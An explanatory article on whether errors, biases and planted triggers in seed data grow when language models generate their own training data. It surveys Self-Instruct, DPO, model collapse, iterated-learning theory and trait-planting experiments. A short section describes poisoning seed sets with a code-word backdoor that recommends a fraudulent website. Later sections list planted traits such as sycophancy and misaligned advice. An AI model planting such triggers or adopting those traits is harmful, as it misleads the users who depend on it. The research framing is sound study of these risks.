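# Whether small flaws in seed data grow when AI models generate their own training data

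## How models generate their own training data, and what a seed flaw is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to follow instructions partly from examples that pair an instruction with a good answer. Writing these examples by hand takes time and money, so developers often write only a small starting set, the *seed data*, and have a model generate the rest from it. Seed data may consist of instructions, examples or general principles. Developers train a model on the generated examples, and that model may then generate the examples for its successor. One cycle of generating and training is a *round*, and the model it produces is a *generation*. A *seed flaw* is an error or bias in the seed data. Over the rounds, it may become stronger or more frequent (*amplification*), stay about the same (*persistence*) or weaken (*decay*).

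One of the best-known seed sets, the 175 tasks that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) and their labmates wrote for *SELF-INSTRUCT*, contains a mistake that shows how this could happen. One task is to extract all the country names from a paragraph about the James Bond novel *Dr. No*. The reference answer is "English, British, Jamaica, the United Kingdom, German, Chinese, Britain, the United States", but half of those entries are not countries.

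The example is part of a fixed prompt that OpenAI's GPT-3 received whenever it wrote an answer for most kinds of new task. Suppose the new task is to list the countries in a news report. GPT-3 reads the *Dr. No* example, invents a report about French farmers and a minister from Spain, and answers "French, Spain". This new example passes an automatic filter that checks for length and repetition, and developers then train a model on it. If that model writes the data for another round, it may count "French" as a country even when the *Dr. No* example is no longer in the prompt. The news report is made up for illustration, but the prompt and the filter are real. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many generated answers repeated the mistake.

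### The Self-Instruct procedure

Self-Instruct, the method this example comes from, starts with a pool of the 175 human-written tasks and adds generated ones to it. At each step, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier, and prints them as a numbered list. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions. It then identifies which of these are classification tasks, whose answers come from a short list of labels, and writes an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it writes the label first, because writing the input first produced inputs skewed toward one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without errors.

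A filter then admits a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction stays below a set limit (a ROUGE-L score of 0.7). Other rules drop duplicates, instructions that are too long or too short, and answers that repeat the input. The run produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, about 470 for each seed task, and cost around $600. Wang and colleagues then trained the original GPT-3 on the generated examples. Its score on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with human annotation. The whole run counts as one round because the same unmodified GPT-3 wrote everything and training took place only once, at the end.

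How often a flaw appears in GPT-3's prompts depends on where it is in the seed data. A badly worded seed instruction has a 6 in 175 chance, about 3.4 percent, of appearing in any one prompt for new instructions, and that chance does not fall as the pool grows. The *Dr. No* answer was in the prompt for all 40,861 non-classification instructions. A wrong answer outside the fixed prompts does not affect generation, because the numbered lists show instructions without their answers.

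None of the filters tests whether an answer is true, and in an audit, only 54 percent of sampled examples were valid in every part. One rule deletes examples that pair the same input with different answers, which can catch contradictions but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Seed data also influence what current models write. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,000 queries under each of several conditions, some with the 175 Self-Instruct seeds and some with none. Different models wrote markedly different queries when they had no seeds. Adding seeds moved the queries closer to the seed set and, in most cases, made them cover a wider range of topics. This shows how a flaw in the seeds could reach the generated data, but the test measured topics, not flaws. Yu and colleagues list detecting bias that grows from seed data as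 an open problem.

### Distillation from a teacher

In Self-Instruct a model learns from its own output, whereas in *distillation* a *teacher* model supplies the training signal for a separate *student* model. Wang and colleagues also tried distillation. They had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the answers, and GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10 percent better than GPT-3 trained on its own answers.

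*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes newer ways to train models on text they generate. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher rates every token (a word or piece of a word). In self-distillation, one model is both student and teacher, but it sees a hint only as the teacher. The software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly this way, using a judging model to insert hints based on a list of common bugs. A short list like this is also seed data, and a wrong entry in it would reach the student as a correction rather than as an example to copy.

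### Errors, biases and planted triggers

A *seed flaw* can be an error, a bias or a planted trigger. The *Dr. No* answer is an error because there is a right answer, and anyone who checks the example can find the mistake.

A bias may be invisible in any single example. Suppose a seed set contains twelve short biographies of nurses, all of them women. Each biography may be accurate. The bias is in the proportion of women, which can only be found by counting across the set.

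*Poisoning* means deliberately placing harmful or misleading examples in training data. One aim of poisoning is to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain string or feature, called the *trigger*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) cites an image classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit because of a backdoor. An attacker might plant a trigger in a seed set by adding a task whose instruction contains an odd code word and whose answer recommends a fraudulent website. Tests that never use the code word would not reveal the backdoor.

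Generated data also contain flaws that did not come from the seeds. In the grammar task, for example, GPT-3's preference for grammatical sentences came from the model. Wang and colleagues worried that their procedure might amplify social stereotypes, which could come from the seeds or the model. Experimenters who want to track a seed flaw therefore usually add one themselves and compare the result with a model that never received it.

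### Two ways to train on the data

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which Self-Instruct uses, trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For each token in an answer, it adjusts the model to make that token more likely.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works with pairs: for one prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, the more laborious method then in use. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training minimises

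−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The bracket measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. The function σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy.

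If a fifth of the teacher's answers contain a flaw, SFT trains the student to produce it about a fifth of the time. DPO has no such target rate. When the preferred answers contain the flaw more often than the rejected ones, DPO rewards any change that makes the flaw more likely, and only β and the end of training limit the increase. The result therefore depends heavily on who or what picks the preferred answer, which may be a person, a judge model or, in Anthropic's method Constitutional AI, a model that applies written principles.

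### Four choices in the design of a loop

Studies that run several rounds differ in four respects, and later results turn on them.

In a *restart* design, every round trains a fresh copy of the original model, so a flaw can pass from one generation to the next only through the generated data. In *continual training*, each round further trains the previous round's model. A flaw can then also pass through the model's parameters, so it might survive even if a filter removed every flawed example from the new data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran both designs in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, as did Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, which calls the designs "iterative" and "recursive".

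Developers must also decide whether each round's data replaces earlier data (*replacement*) or is added to it (*accumulation*). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that many prominent studies delete all earlier data after each round, which they consider unlike what leading laboratories do. They are concerned with general decline, where old data helps because the oldest data is human-written and sound. A seed flaw, however, is in the oldest data, so accumulation keeps it in every training set, along with the sound examples around it.

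*Fresh data* come from outside the loop, usually from people. Xie and Hu write the training mixture at round *t* as

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D₀ + λ_t p_t

where D₀ stands for human data, p_t for the model's output and λ_t for the share of model output in the mixture. If a tenth of the output contains a flaw, the human data contain none and λ_t is 0.8, then 8 percent of the mixture contains it. Some human text can also enter inside the generated examples. In one version of their experiment, Proskurina and colleagues began every generated biography with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one.

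*Selection* is any step that keeps or rewards some outputs over others. A test that runs generated code can remove errors, while a judge model may add a slant. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, and AI-generated preferences are the reverse. In a large dataset, random mistakes in different directions partly cancel out, but a consistent slant does not. AI judgements are still tempting because they cost less than a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 items in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer 54 percent of the time without a written scoring guide and 75 percent with one.

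| Loop | Each round starts from | Earlier generated data | Human text each round | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | original model (one round only) | accumulate in the pool | six seed instructions in each prompt for new tasks | filters for form and novelty |
| Roe and colleagues, SFT | original model | replaced | none in the answers | none |
| Roe and colleagues, main DPO design | previous round's model | replaced | none in the answers | newest model's answers preferred to the original model's |
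| Proskurina and colleagues, "iterative" | same starting model | replaced | openings of biographies, or three samples in the prompt | none |
| Proskurina and colleagues, "recursive" | previous round's model | replaced | openings of biographies, or three samples in the prompt | none |

### Three meanings of "amplification"

Researchers measure a flaw's growth in different ways. Growth can mean that a larger share of the generated examples contains the flaw. For planted content, that share is called the *infection rate*. Growth can also mean that the trained model shows the flaw more often or more strongly when tested, or that the flaw spreads to tasks where the seed data had none.

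These quantities may not rise and fall together. The invented figures below describe a loop with continual training in which developers add more human-written data every round. The seed flaw is confusing nationalities with countries, and no seed task is about languages.

| Round | Training examples with the mistake | Country questions the model gets wrong in this way | Language questions the model gets wrong in this way |
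|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 38% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 44% | 9% |

The flawed share of the data falls because human-written examples dilute it, but the behaviour still grows because each round pushes an already affected model a little further. Someone who inspected only the data would therefore conclude that the flaw was shrinking, even though questioning the model would show it growing.

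Whether a trait counts as amplified also depends on the baseline. Roe and colleagues use a judge model to score each generation's answers for the planted trait from 1 to 100. They count a run as amplification if, at the fourth cycle or later, the score is at least 15 points above that of the first model trained on the seed data. A trait that jumps during the initial training on the seed data and then holds steady therefore counts as persisting, even though it would show a large increase compared with the model before any seed training.

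### Model collapse is something else

*Model collapse* is the best-known danger of training models on model output, and people easily confuse it with the growth of a seed flaw. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Here it means the loss of rare content and quality when models train repeatedly on model output. Xie and Hu describe how common patterns take up more and more of the data, rare ones thin out, and the output becomes uniform. This can happen even when the seed data has no flaws.

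Collapse could even remove a seed flaw if the flaw is rare. A loop that loses rare content may also lose a trigger that occurs in one example out of a thousand. But the same process would strengthen a stereotype that most of the examples share.

Proskurina and colleagues found a case in which a model's bias and general quality did not worsen together. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for five rounds on biographies it had written, and measured how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women. In the continual design with human-written openings, inequality rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 42.1 to 42.0. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict, also improved, but this is weak evidence of quality because they computed it on each round's own training text,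 and a model's increasingly uniform output is easy to predict. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three samples, inequality rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the MMLU score had dropped to 24.6, about what guessing among four options would give.

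## What mathematical models predict about a small flaw

A bias can rise and then fall back, as it did in the whole-biography runs of Proskurina and colleagues, because several forces act on a flaw at once. Mathematical models let researchers study these forces one at a time. Four matter for a small seed flaw: copying and dilution, chance, the model's own tendencies, and selection. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers unless they name a study.

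### Copying and dilution

Suppose that a small share *p* of the training examples contains a flaw. The trained model reproduces it in a share *k·p* of its output, where *k* is the copying factor. With *k* = 1 the model repeats the flaw exactly as often as it saw it, and with *k* = 1.1 it does so 10 percent more often. Developers then mix this output with fresh data. If fresh data make up a share *h* of the mixture, and a share *q* of the fresh data has the flaw, the share in the next round is

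p′ = h·q + (1 − h)·k·p

As an illustration, let 1 percent of the seed examples list a nationality as a country, and let *k* be 1.1.

| Fresh data in each round | Flawed share after ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.6% | keeps growing |
| 20%, all clean | 0.28% | vanishes |
| 20%, of which 1% flawed | 1.48% | settles at 1.67% |

Without fresh data, the flaw's share of the data grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. Adding clean fresh data lowers that factor to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so the flaw fades. If the people who write the fresh data make the same mistake 1 percent of the time, the flaw ends up more common than in either the seed data or the fresh data, because the model amplifies a mistake that people keep adding.

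Clean fresh data remove the flaw when (1 − *h*)·*k* is below 1, which means their share of the mixture, *h*, must exceed 1 − 1/*k*. That threshold is about 9 percent for *k* = 1.1 and 50 percent for *k* = 2. The formula only works for rare flaws, because a flaw's share can't grow past 100 percent.

The copying factor depends partly on how developers select the model's answers. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two jobs. Two models may learn the same thing from this data and still produce different labels. A model that always gives the most likely label will call every woman a nurse, raising the share of nurses from 67 to 100 percent in one round. A model that draws labels at random, in the proportions it learned, will call two thirds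 of the women nurses and leave the share unchanged.

The table assumes replacement. Accumulation slows the growth, because the seed data stay in every training set. If each round adds a batch as large as the seed set, the flaw in the example reaches only 1.2 percent after ten rounds without any fresh data. (Proofs and tests have also shown that accumulation limits model collapse.)

### Chance

Generated data are a random sample of what a model could have written, so they can miss a rare flaw. If a model produces a flaw once in every 1,000 outputs and writes 1,000 examples, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains it. In a restart design with replacement, the flaw would then disappear unless something reintroduced it.

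Geneticists call random change in how common each variant is "drift". *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) proposes drift as a baseline for changes in human language. In the simplest version, a speaker remembers a fixed number of past utterances, repeats one at random, and stores the copy in place of another. No variant has any advantage, yet all but one eventually die out. Each variant's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share. A flaw that starts at 1 percent therefore vanishes in about 99 percent of runs of this model and takes over in the rest.

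The average over many chains stays at 1 percent throughout, although no single chain ends there. An experimenter who reports only the average would think the flaw persists, even though almost every chain is losing it.

But this takes a long time. With 1,000 examples per round, only about 18 percent of chains will have lost the flaw after ten rounds, and a takeover takes about 2,000 rounds on average. The drift before then matters more for a real experiment. Over ten rounds, the flaw's share typically drifts by about one percentage point, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent in a single chain is weak evidence of amplification. With 50,000 examples per round, the typical drift is only 0.14 points, and the same rise would be hard to attribute to chance.

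Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe repeated training as a random walk in which more examples make each step shorter. In their simplest case, each generation estimates the average of a bell curve from *n* numbers that the previous generation produced. Every round adds 1/*n* to the variance of the estimate, so the error grows without limit. If the number of examples starts at *n* and doubles each round, the total variance never exceeds 2/*n*. They prove that the sample must grow faster than in proportion to the round number to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the estimation method is biased.

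### The learner's own leanings

A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text before it receives any seed data, so it is more likely to give some answers than others. Bayesian statistics represents a learner's initial leanings as a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before it receives the data.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of Bayesian learners. Each learner sees examples from the one before and weighs every hypothesis by its prior probability and by how well it explains the examples. The learner then draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to those weights and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. If all the learners share the same prior, the chance of finding a given hypothesis late in the chain approaches its prior probability, regardless of the seed data.

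The proof rests on a balance of flows. Write π(*a*) for the prior probability of hypothesis *a*, P(*d*|*a*) for the chance that *a* produces the data *d*, and P(*d*) for the overall chance of *d*. The chance that a learner with hypothesis *a* is followed by one with *b* is

T(a→b) = Σ_d P(d|a) · P(d|b) π(b) / P(d)

Multiplying both sides by π(*a*) gives an expression that stays the same when *a* and *b* are swapped. So once the hypotheses occur in their prior proportions, as many chains switch from *a* to *b* as from *b* to *a*, and the proportions stop changing.

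Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "flawed" and "sound", and the prior for "flawed" is 0.1. Each learner passes on a single example, which matches that learner's hypothesis 80 percent of the time. The table gives the chance that a learner is flawed.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed seed | 100% | 25% | 12.6% | 10.4% |
| Sound seed | 0% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 10.0% |

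Most of a flaw in the seed data disappears within two rounds, but the flaw also appears when the seed data is clean, because the learner introduces it. Cleaning the seed data would therefore change almost nothing here.

People behave in much the same way. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish (2007) had participants pass relationships between numbers along chains and confirmed that the chains converge to the learners' leanings. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes one such test, in which the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory. The next person copied that drawing, and so on. After nine rounds, the points lay along a rising line.

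The more examples each learner passes on, the more slowly the seed's influence fades. In the two-hypothesis case, if each learner passes on ten examples instead of one, a chain with a flawed seed still has about a 50 percent chance of being flawed after ten rounds. Chazelle and Wang prove that the seed's influence can last forever if the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the round number. By their formula, 67 examples in the first round, rising to 118 in the hundredth, are enough to preserve the flaw in at least 95 percent of chains. Developers typically train on thousands of examples, so for an ideal Bayesian learner, a consistent seed flaw could outlast any realistic number of rounds.

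However, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. They expect the theory to fit better when a model learns from examples in its prompt and its parameters stay fixed, and they used chains of GPT-4 answers to estimate that model's priors. The theory fits training less well. In a restart design, each generation at least begins with the same leanings, but in continual training, each generation inherits changed leanings from the last, so the theorem no longer applies. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that passing on 50,000 passages of text per round slowed the growth of a model's biases but did not stop it. The idealised calculation requires far fewer examples, which suggests that the influence of a real network's leanings fades more slowly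 with more data than a Bayesian learner's would.

### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

The convergence theorem assumes that learners draw a hypothesis at random, but learners that always pick the most likely one can amplify a flaw. Suppose the prior favours the flaw only slightly, at 60 percent, and each learner passes on two examples that are each 80 percent reliable. Learners that draw at random end up flawed 60 percent of the time, matching the prior, while those that pick the most likely hypothesis end up flawed 90 percent of the time, because they choose the flaw whenever the two examples conflict.

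*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory of self-training on this second kind of learner. It proves that, over enough rounds, a chain of such learners settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This is an idealised limit. In the two-example illustration, noise keeps a tenth of the learners sound indefinitely, but a mild leaning still becomes a strong one.

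The experimenters tested the idea with a puzzle in which several objects may or may not switch on a light. A language model read examples, stated a rule for what each object does, and wrote new examples from its rule. A fresh copy of the model then inferred a rule from those new examples. To introduce a bias, the experimenters named one object "screen" and added a remark to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples offered little evidence about the rule, in five of the six cases the probability that the model classified the screen as "off" rose to nearly 1. Stronger evidence limited the bias. The models learned only from their prompts, so the experiment supports the theory under the conditions where it fits best.

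In a second test, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with several rounds of DPO, using a judge model to rank the answers by helpfulness. The answers grew longer from round to round and ended up much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, although nobody had instructed the judge to reward length. The trained model, the judge, or both could have a bias toward longer answers, and the experiment does not show which.

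### Selection

Selection multiplies the odds of a flaw, meaning the ratio of flawed to sound examples. Suppose a judge model is twice as likely to keep a flawed answer as a sound one. A flaw in 1 percent of the examples starts with odds of 1 to 99, and each round doubles them. After seven rounds the odds are 128 to 99, so the flaw is in 56 percent of the examples, and after ten rounds it is in 91 percent. If the judge's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.1, the flaw would take 49 rounds to reach more than half of the examples, and if the factor were below 1, the flaw would become rarer.

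With a factor of 2, the flaw disappears only if at least half of the mixture is clean fresh data. If only 20 percent is, the flaw grows until it makes up 60 percent of the model's output.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the general theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their starting point was image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures and let the user enlarge a favourite. The favourites then end up in training data. In the theory, a user chooses among *K* candidates, and the chance of choosing a candidate *x* is proportional to e^{r(x)}, where *r* is a reward that measures how much users like it. When *K* is large, one round of choosing and training changes the model's output distribution from p_t to

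p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^{r}]

where E[e^{r}] is the average of e^{r} over the model's current output. The odds of a flaw therefore double each round if flawed outputs have a reward 0.69 higher than sound ones (the natural logarithm of 2). Choosing among fewer candidates weakens the effect. With the same difference in reward, a rare flaw grows by a factor of 1.6 per round when users choose among four candidates and 1.33 when they choose between two. No output can gain more than a factor of *K* in one round.

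Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without fresh data, the loop ends with only the highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions to one another. So if flawed and sound answers share the top reward, their ratio stays the same and the flaw persists. If the flaw lowers the reward even slightly, it eventually disappears, and if it raises the reward, eventually only flawed answers remain.

They also show that *t* rounds of choosing among many candidates have the same effect as a single run of reinforcement learning with β = 1/*t*. β has the same role as in DPO, so each additional round lowers β and lets the model move further from the reference copy, even though every round only trains it to imitate examples.

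An experiment tested the theory by retraining an image generator ten times on its own pictures. The generator was first trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images, using a reward to select them. When the reward was the probability a classifier assigned to "airplane", the output collapsed to airplanes. Another run is more relevant to hidden flaws. Its reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned to an image. This reward didn't specify a class, but the class proportions still became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real photographs, so that only a third of the data were generated, kept the classes roughly equal.

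The theory does not guarantee that result, because the proof that real data keep the model near its starting point covers only loops in which selected output makes up less than 1/*K* of the mixture, or less than a quarter when users choose among four candidates. The result also depends on honest selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers corrupted the selection in a similar CIFAR-10 loop, and a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage.

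### What filters remove and what they leave

Whether selection removes a flaw depends on what the filter can detect, as two more tests by Ren and colleagues show. In the light puzzle, they added a program that checked the model's rule against the eight original examples in each round. The final rules of an older version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight examples without the check and 7.7 with it, so the check removed most of the errors that built up without it. But the planted leaning about the screen appeared in 70 percent of the final rules without the check and 80 percent with it. The experimenters had chosen examples that fitted the rule equally well with or without the leaning, so a test of correctness could not remove it.

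In another test, models made up 20 acronyms per round, each time working from the previous round's list. Language models tend to favor acronyms that spell common words. When at least 4 of the 20 seed acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to between 92 and 98 percent, and from a seed with only 2 it reached 44 percent. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the final share between 22 and 50 percent. This filter targeted the tendency directly and worked, although the share still ended higher than it started for the seeds with the fewest common words.

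Real loops often contain more than one selector. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a loop with two: an owner who filters what the model learns from, and a public that decides which outputs to share and keep. They find three long-run outcomes:

- If both like the same outputs best, only those outputs survive.
- If their favourites overlap in part, only the overlap survives.
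- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's taste decides only among them.

In each case, the surviving outputs keep the proportions they had in the first model, so a seed flaw that both selectors overlook or like equally remains. Falahati and colleagues prove that, when the selectors have different favourites, no loop of this kind can at once keep both selectors' favourites in circulation, give both selectors equal influence and reach a long-run result that doesn't depend on the seed data.

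The owner's advantage comes from how the paper sets up the loop. The model learns from the owner's selection, while the public's choices go into a data pool. If both selections fed back fully into training, their effects would multiply. An owner's filter that halves the odds of a flaw and a public that triples them would together raise the odds by half each round, and the flaw would eventually dominate. The paper's test with GPT-2 is inconclusive. The two selectors preferred sentences of different lengths, and when their ranges did not overlap, the average settled at around four words. But the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and the result supports the owner's advantage only if the second range is correct.

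All these results assume that users' preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets preferences change with what the model shows users. The loop can then settle at different points, and the preferences may drift. A flaw that users dislike at first might become acceptable as they see more of it.

### A ceiling on growth when people keep adding data

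Taori and Hashimoto asked how far a bias can grow if people keep contributing some of the data. Their answer depends on the *calibration error* δ, the largest difference one round of training can create between how often something occurs in the training data and how often the model predicts it.

A simplified version shows where the ceiling comes from. Let *D* be the difference between the model's rate and the human rate. Fresh human data in a share *h* shrink the difference to (1 − h)·D in the next training set, and training then adds at most δ:

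D′ = (1 − h)·D + δ

The difference settles at δ/h, where δ is the amount added each round and h is the human share of the data. If each round adds one percentage point and a fifth of the data is human, the difference grows from 1 to 1.8 to 2.4 points and never exceeds 5. Taori and Hashimoto prove the same limit for a loop in which data accumulate, provided that calibration error does not increase as the dataset grows. They then tested the limit in three kinds of loop. The table shows the runs in which the model supplied 80 percent of the new data.

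| Task and measure | Rounds | Change | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, half of them dogs: share labelled "dog" | 90 | up 0.8 points | held |
| Labelling activities where about 70% of the people are women: share labelled female | 16 | 90% to 97% | above 100%, so no constraint |
| GPT-2 completing sentences by random sampling: quotation marks per text | 13 | 0.4 to 0.6 | held |
| GPT-2 completing sentences by searching for the likeliest text: quotation marks per text | 13 | 2.5 to 5.7 | exceeded |

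Bias in the dog labels grew only slightly, and someone tracking accuracy alone would have missed it, because the classifier became more accurate over the same rounds as it gained data. In the activity task, most of the bias was present before any feedback. The first model labelled 90 percent of the people as female when the true figure was about 70 percent, so δ was already 20 points and the ceiling was 5 × 20 = 100 points above the human rate.

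GPT-2 exceeded the ceiling when it used beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation and is the language-model counterpart of labelling every woman a nurse. This does not refute the theorem, because Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too small, and a language model using beam search may not have a stable calibration error. But it does mean that a developer cannot rely on a ceiling calculated from the first generation alone.

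Beam search also reduced one flaw, lowering the share of toxic completions from 14.5 to 11.5 percent. The human-written continuations were toxic 23 percent of the time. Beam search favours the most likely text, which amplifies whatever is already common, and most text is not toxic.

### Flaws that enter once and flaws that act in every round

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from whether a flaw enters the loop once or acts again in every round. Suppose a fifth of the data is fresh and clean and the model copies at *k* = 1. A flaw that enters once, at 1 percent, falls to 0.11 percent after ten rounds and keeps falling. If every round instead adds one percentage point of the flaw, it rises toward 5 percent and levels off.

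*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that errors fade over successive rounds of training if some of each round's data is fresh. The result applies to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If a share α of each round's data is fresh, an error from *m* rounds ago counts (1 − α)^{2m} times as much as a new one. The exponent is 2*m* because the error measure squares deviations. With 20 percent fresh data, an error's weight falls to about 1 percent after ten rounds. But if new errors of constant size keep arriving, the model never returns to the true distribution. The result holds for small errors and assumes that fresh data come from the true distribution, so it does not cover fresh data that also contain the flaw.

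Which case applies depends on where the seed flaw is. A wrong answer that appears only in the first round's training set enters once. The *Dr. No* answer in the Self-Instruct prompt would affect every round that used the same prompt. A biased judge model also affects every round, as do the original model's biases in a restart design. Accumulation falls between these two cases because the flawed seed examples return in every training set but make up a shrinking share of it.

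A flaw that enters once can still grow, but only if another part of the loop repeatedly reinforces it, such as a judge that favours it or a model that exaggerates it. Correcting the seed data after the first round would then be too late, and developers would have to change the judge or how the model generates text.

### Results that would contradict the models

The formulas can fit almost any single curve with suitable choices of *k* and the selection factor, so a test has to compare chains. The most useful tests compare chains started from flawed and clean seeds, several chains started from the same seed, or chains that use the selector with chains that choose at random.

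| Model | What it predicts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and dilution | A rare flaw changes by the same factor each round, and clean fresh data above 1 − 1/k remove it | The flaw keeps growing with more clean data than that |
| Chance alone | Chains from one seed drift apart, and larger datasets reduce the spread | Nearly all chains move in the same direction |
| Bayesian learners that draw at random | Chains from flawed and clean seeds end at the same level, given enough rounds | They settle at different levels |
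| Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis | A mild leaning grows into a strong one | Chains settle at the strength of the original leaning |
| Selection | The odds change by a steady factor while the selector's taste is fixed, and a random choice stops the change | The flaw grows just as fast under a random choice |
| Data feedback with human data | The deviation stays below δ/h | The deviation passes δ/h although δ was measured in every round |

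A short experiment can rule out some of these models more easily than others. Seven rounds are enough to detect a judge that doubles the odds of a flaw, but ten may be far too few to tell whether chains from different seeds will eventually converge. In the illustration with ten examples per round, half of the chains with a flawed seed were still flawed after ten rounds.

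## Experiments that plant a visible trait and follow it for many rounds

Whether a seed flaw grows depends on quantities that have to be measured, such as how faithfully a model copies a trait from its training data. Roe and colleagues tested this by planting seven conspicuous traits in language models and following them over repeated rounds of training. In most runs the traits persisted or faded. The paper's title calls the process "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. If training is idempotent, a model trained on a gloomy model's answers ends up about as gloomy as that model, and so does every later generation.

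### The traits, the loop and the judge

A reader can recognise most of the traits from a single answer.

| Trait | What an affected model does |
|---|---|
| Bliss | answers a lonely user in mystical, effusive language about flames and spirals |
| Lucky | trusts in fortune and signs when a user is short of time |
| Misalignment | advises a user to put a whole bonus into one start-up |
| Sycophancy | praises a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks |
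| Hopelessness | calls its own advice less reliable than a coin flip |
| Misanthropy | shows contempt for human nature |
| NVIDIA bear | warns against buying shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA |

Language models wrote the seed examples, and every example shows the trait. In the main SFT design, the loop runs as follows:

1. Train a copy of the original model on the seed examples. This is the seed model.
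2. Have the seed model answer open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers alone.
4. Have the new model answer such questions, and return to step 3 with its answers.

This is a restart design with replacement. It has no fresh data to dilute the trait and no filter or judge to favour it, so what happens to the trait depends on copying, chance and the original model's existing tendencies.

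Roe and colleagues measured the trait by asking each generation 12 test questions and having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the answers from 1 to 100. They averaged GPT-4o-mini's plausible scores for each answer, weighted by their probabilities, so equal probabilities for 60 and 70 give 65. GPT-4o-mini also scored how coherent the answers were.

The amplification rule requires a gain of at least 15 points over the seed model in round four or later. A seed model that already scores 90 cannot meet it, because the scale ends at 100. Longer runs also have more chances to pass by luck, since one high score is enough. If noise alone gave the difference a standard deviation of 7 points, a hypothetical figure, up to about one run in 20 would pass within three eligible rounds. A handful of successes among hundreds of runs therefore needs checking, because noise could produce them.

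### Training by imitation

The traits held steady when each generation had enough data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stayed roughly constant, and in longer runs the trait lasted at least 20 rounds. This suggests a copying factor very close to 1. Over 20 rounds, a factor of 0.95 would have left 36 percent of the trait, and a factor of 1.05 would have multiplied it by 2.7 if it had room to grow.

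With little data, the results were erratic. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it faded, and its score was near zero by the sixth round. The hopelessness trait was also erratic. Qwen3-4B's score rose from about 2 before any training to between 83 and 99 with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples, but fell back to the original model's level in runs with nearby numbers of seed examples.

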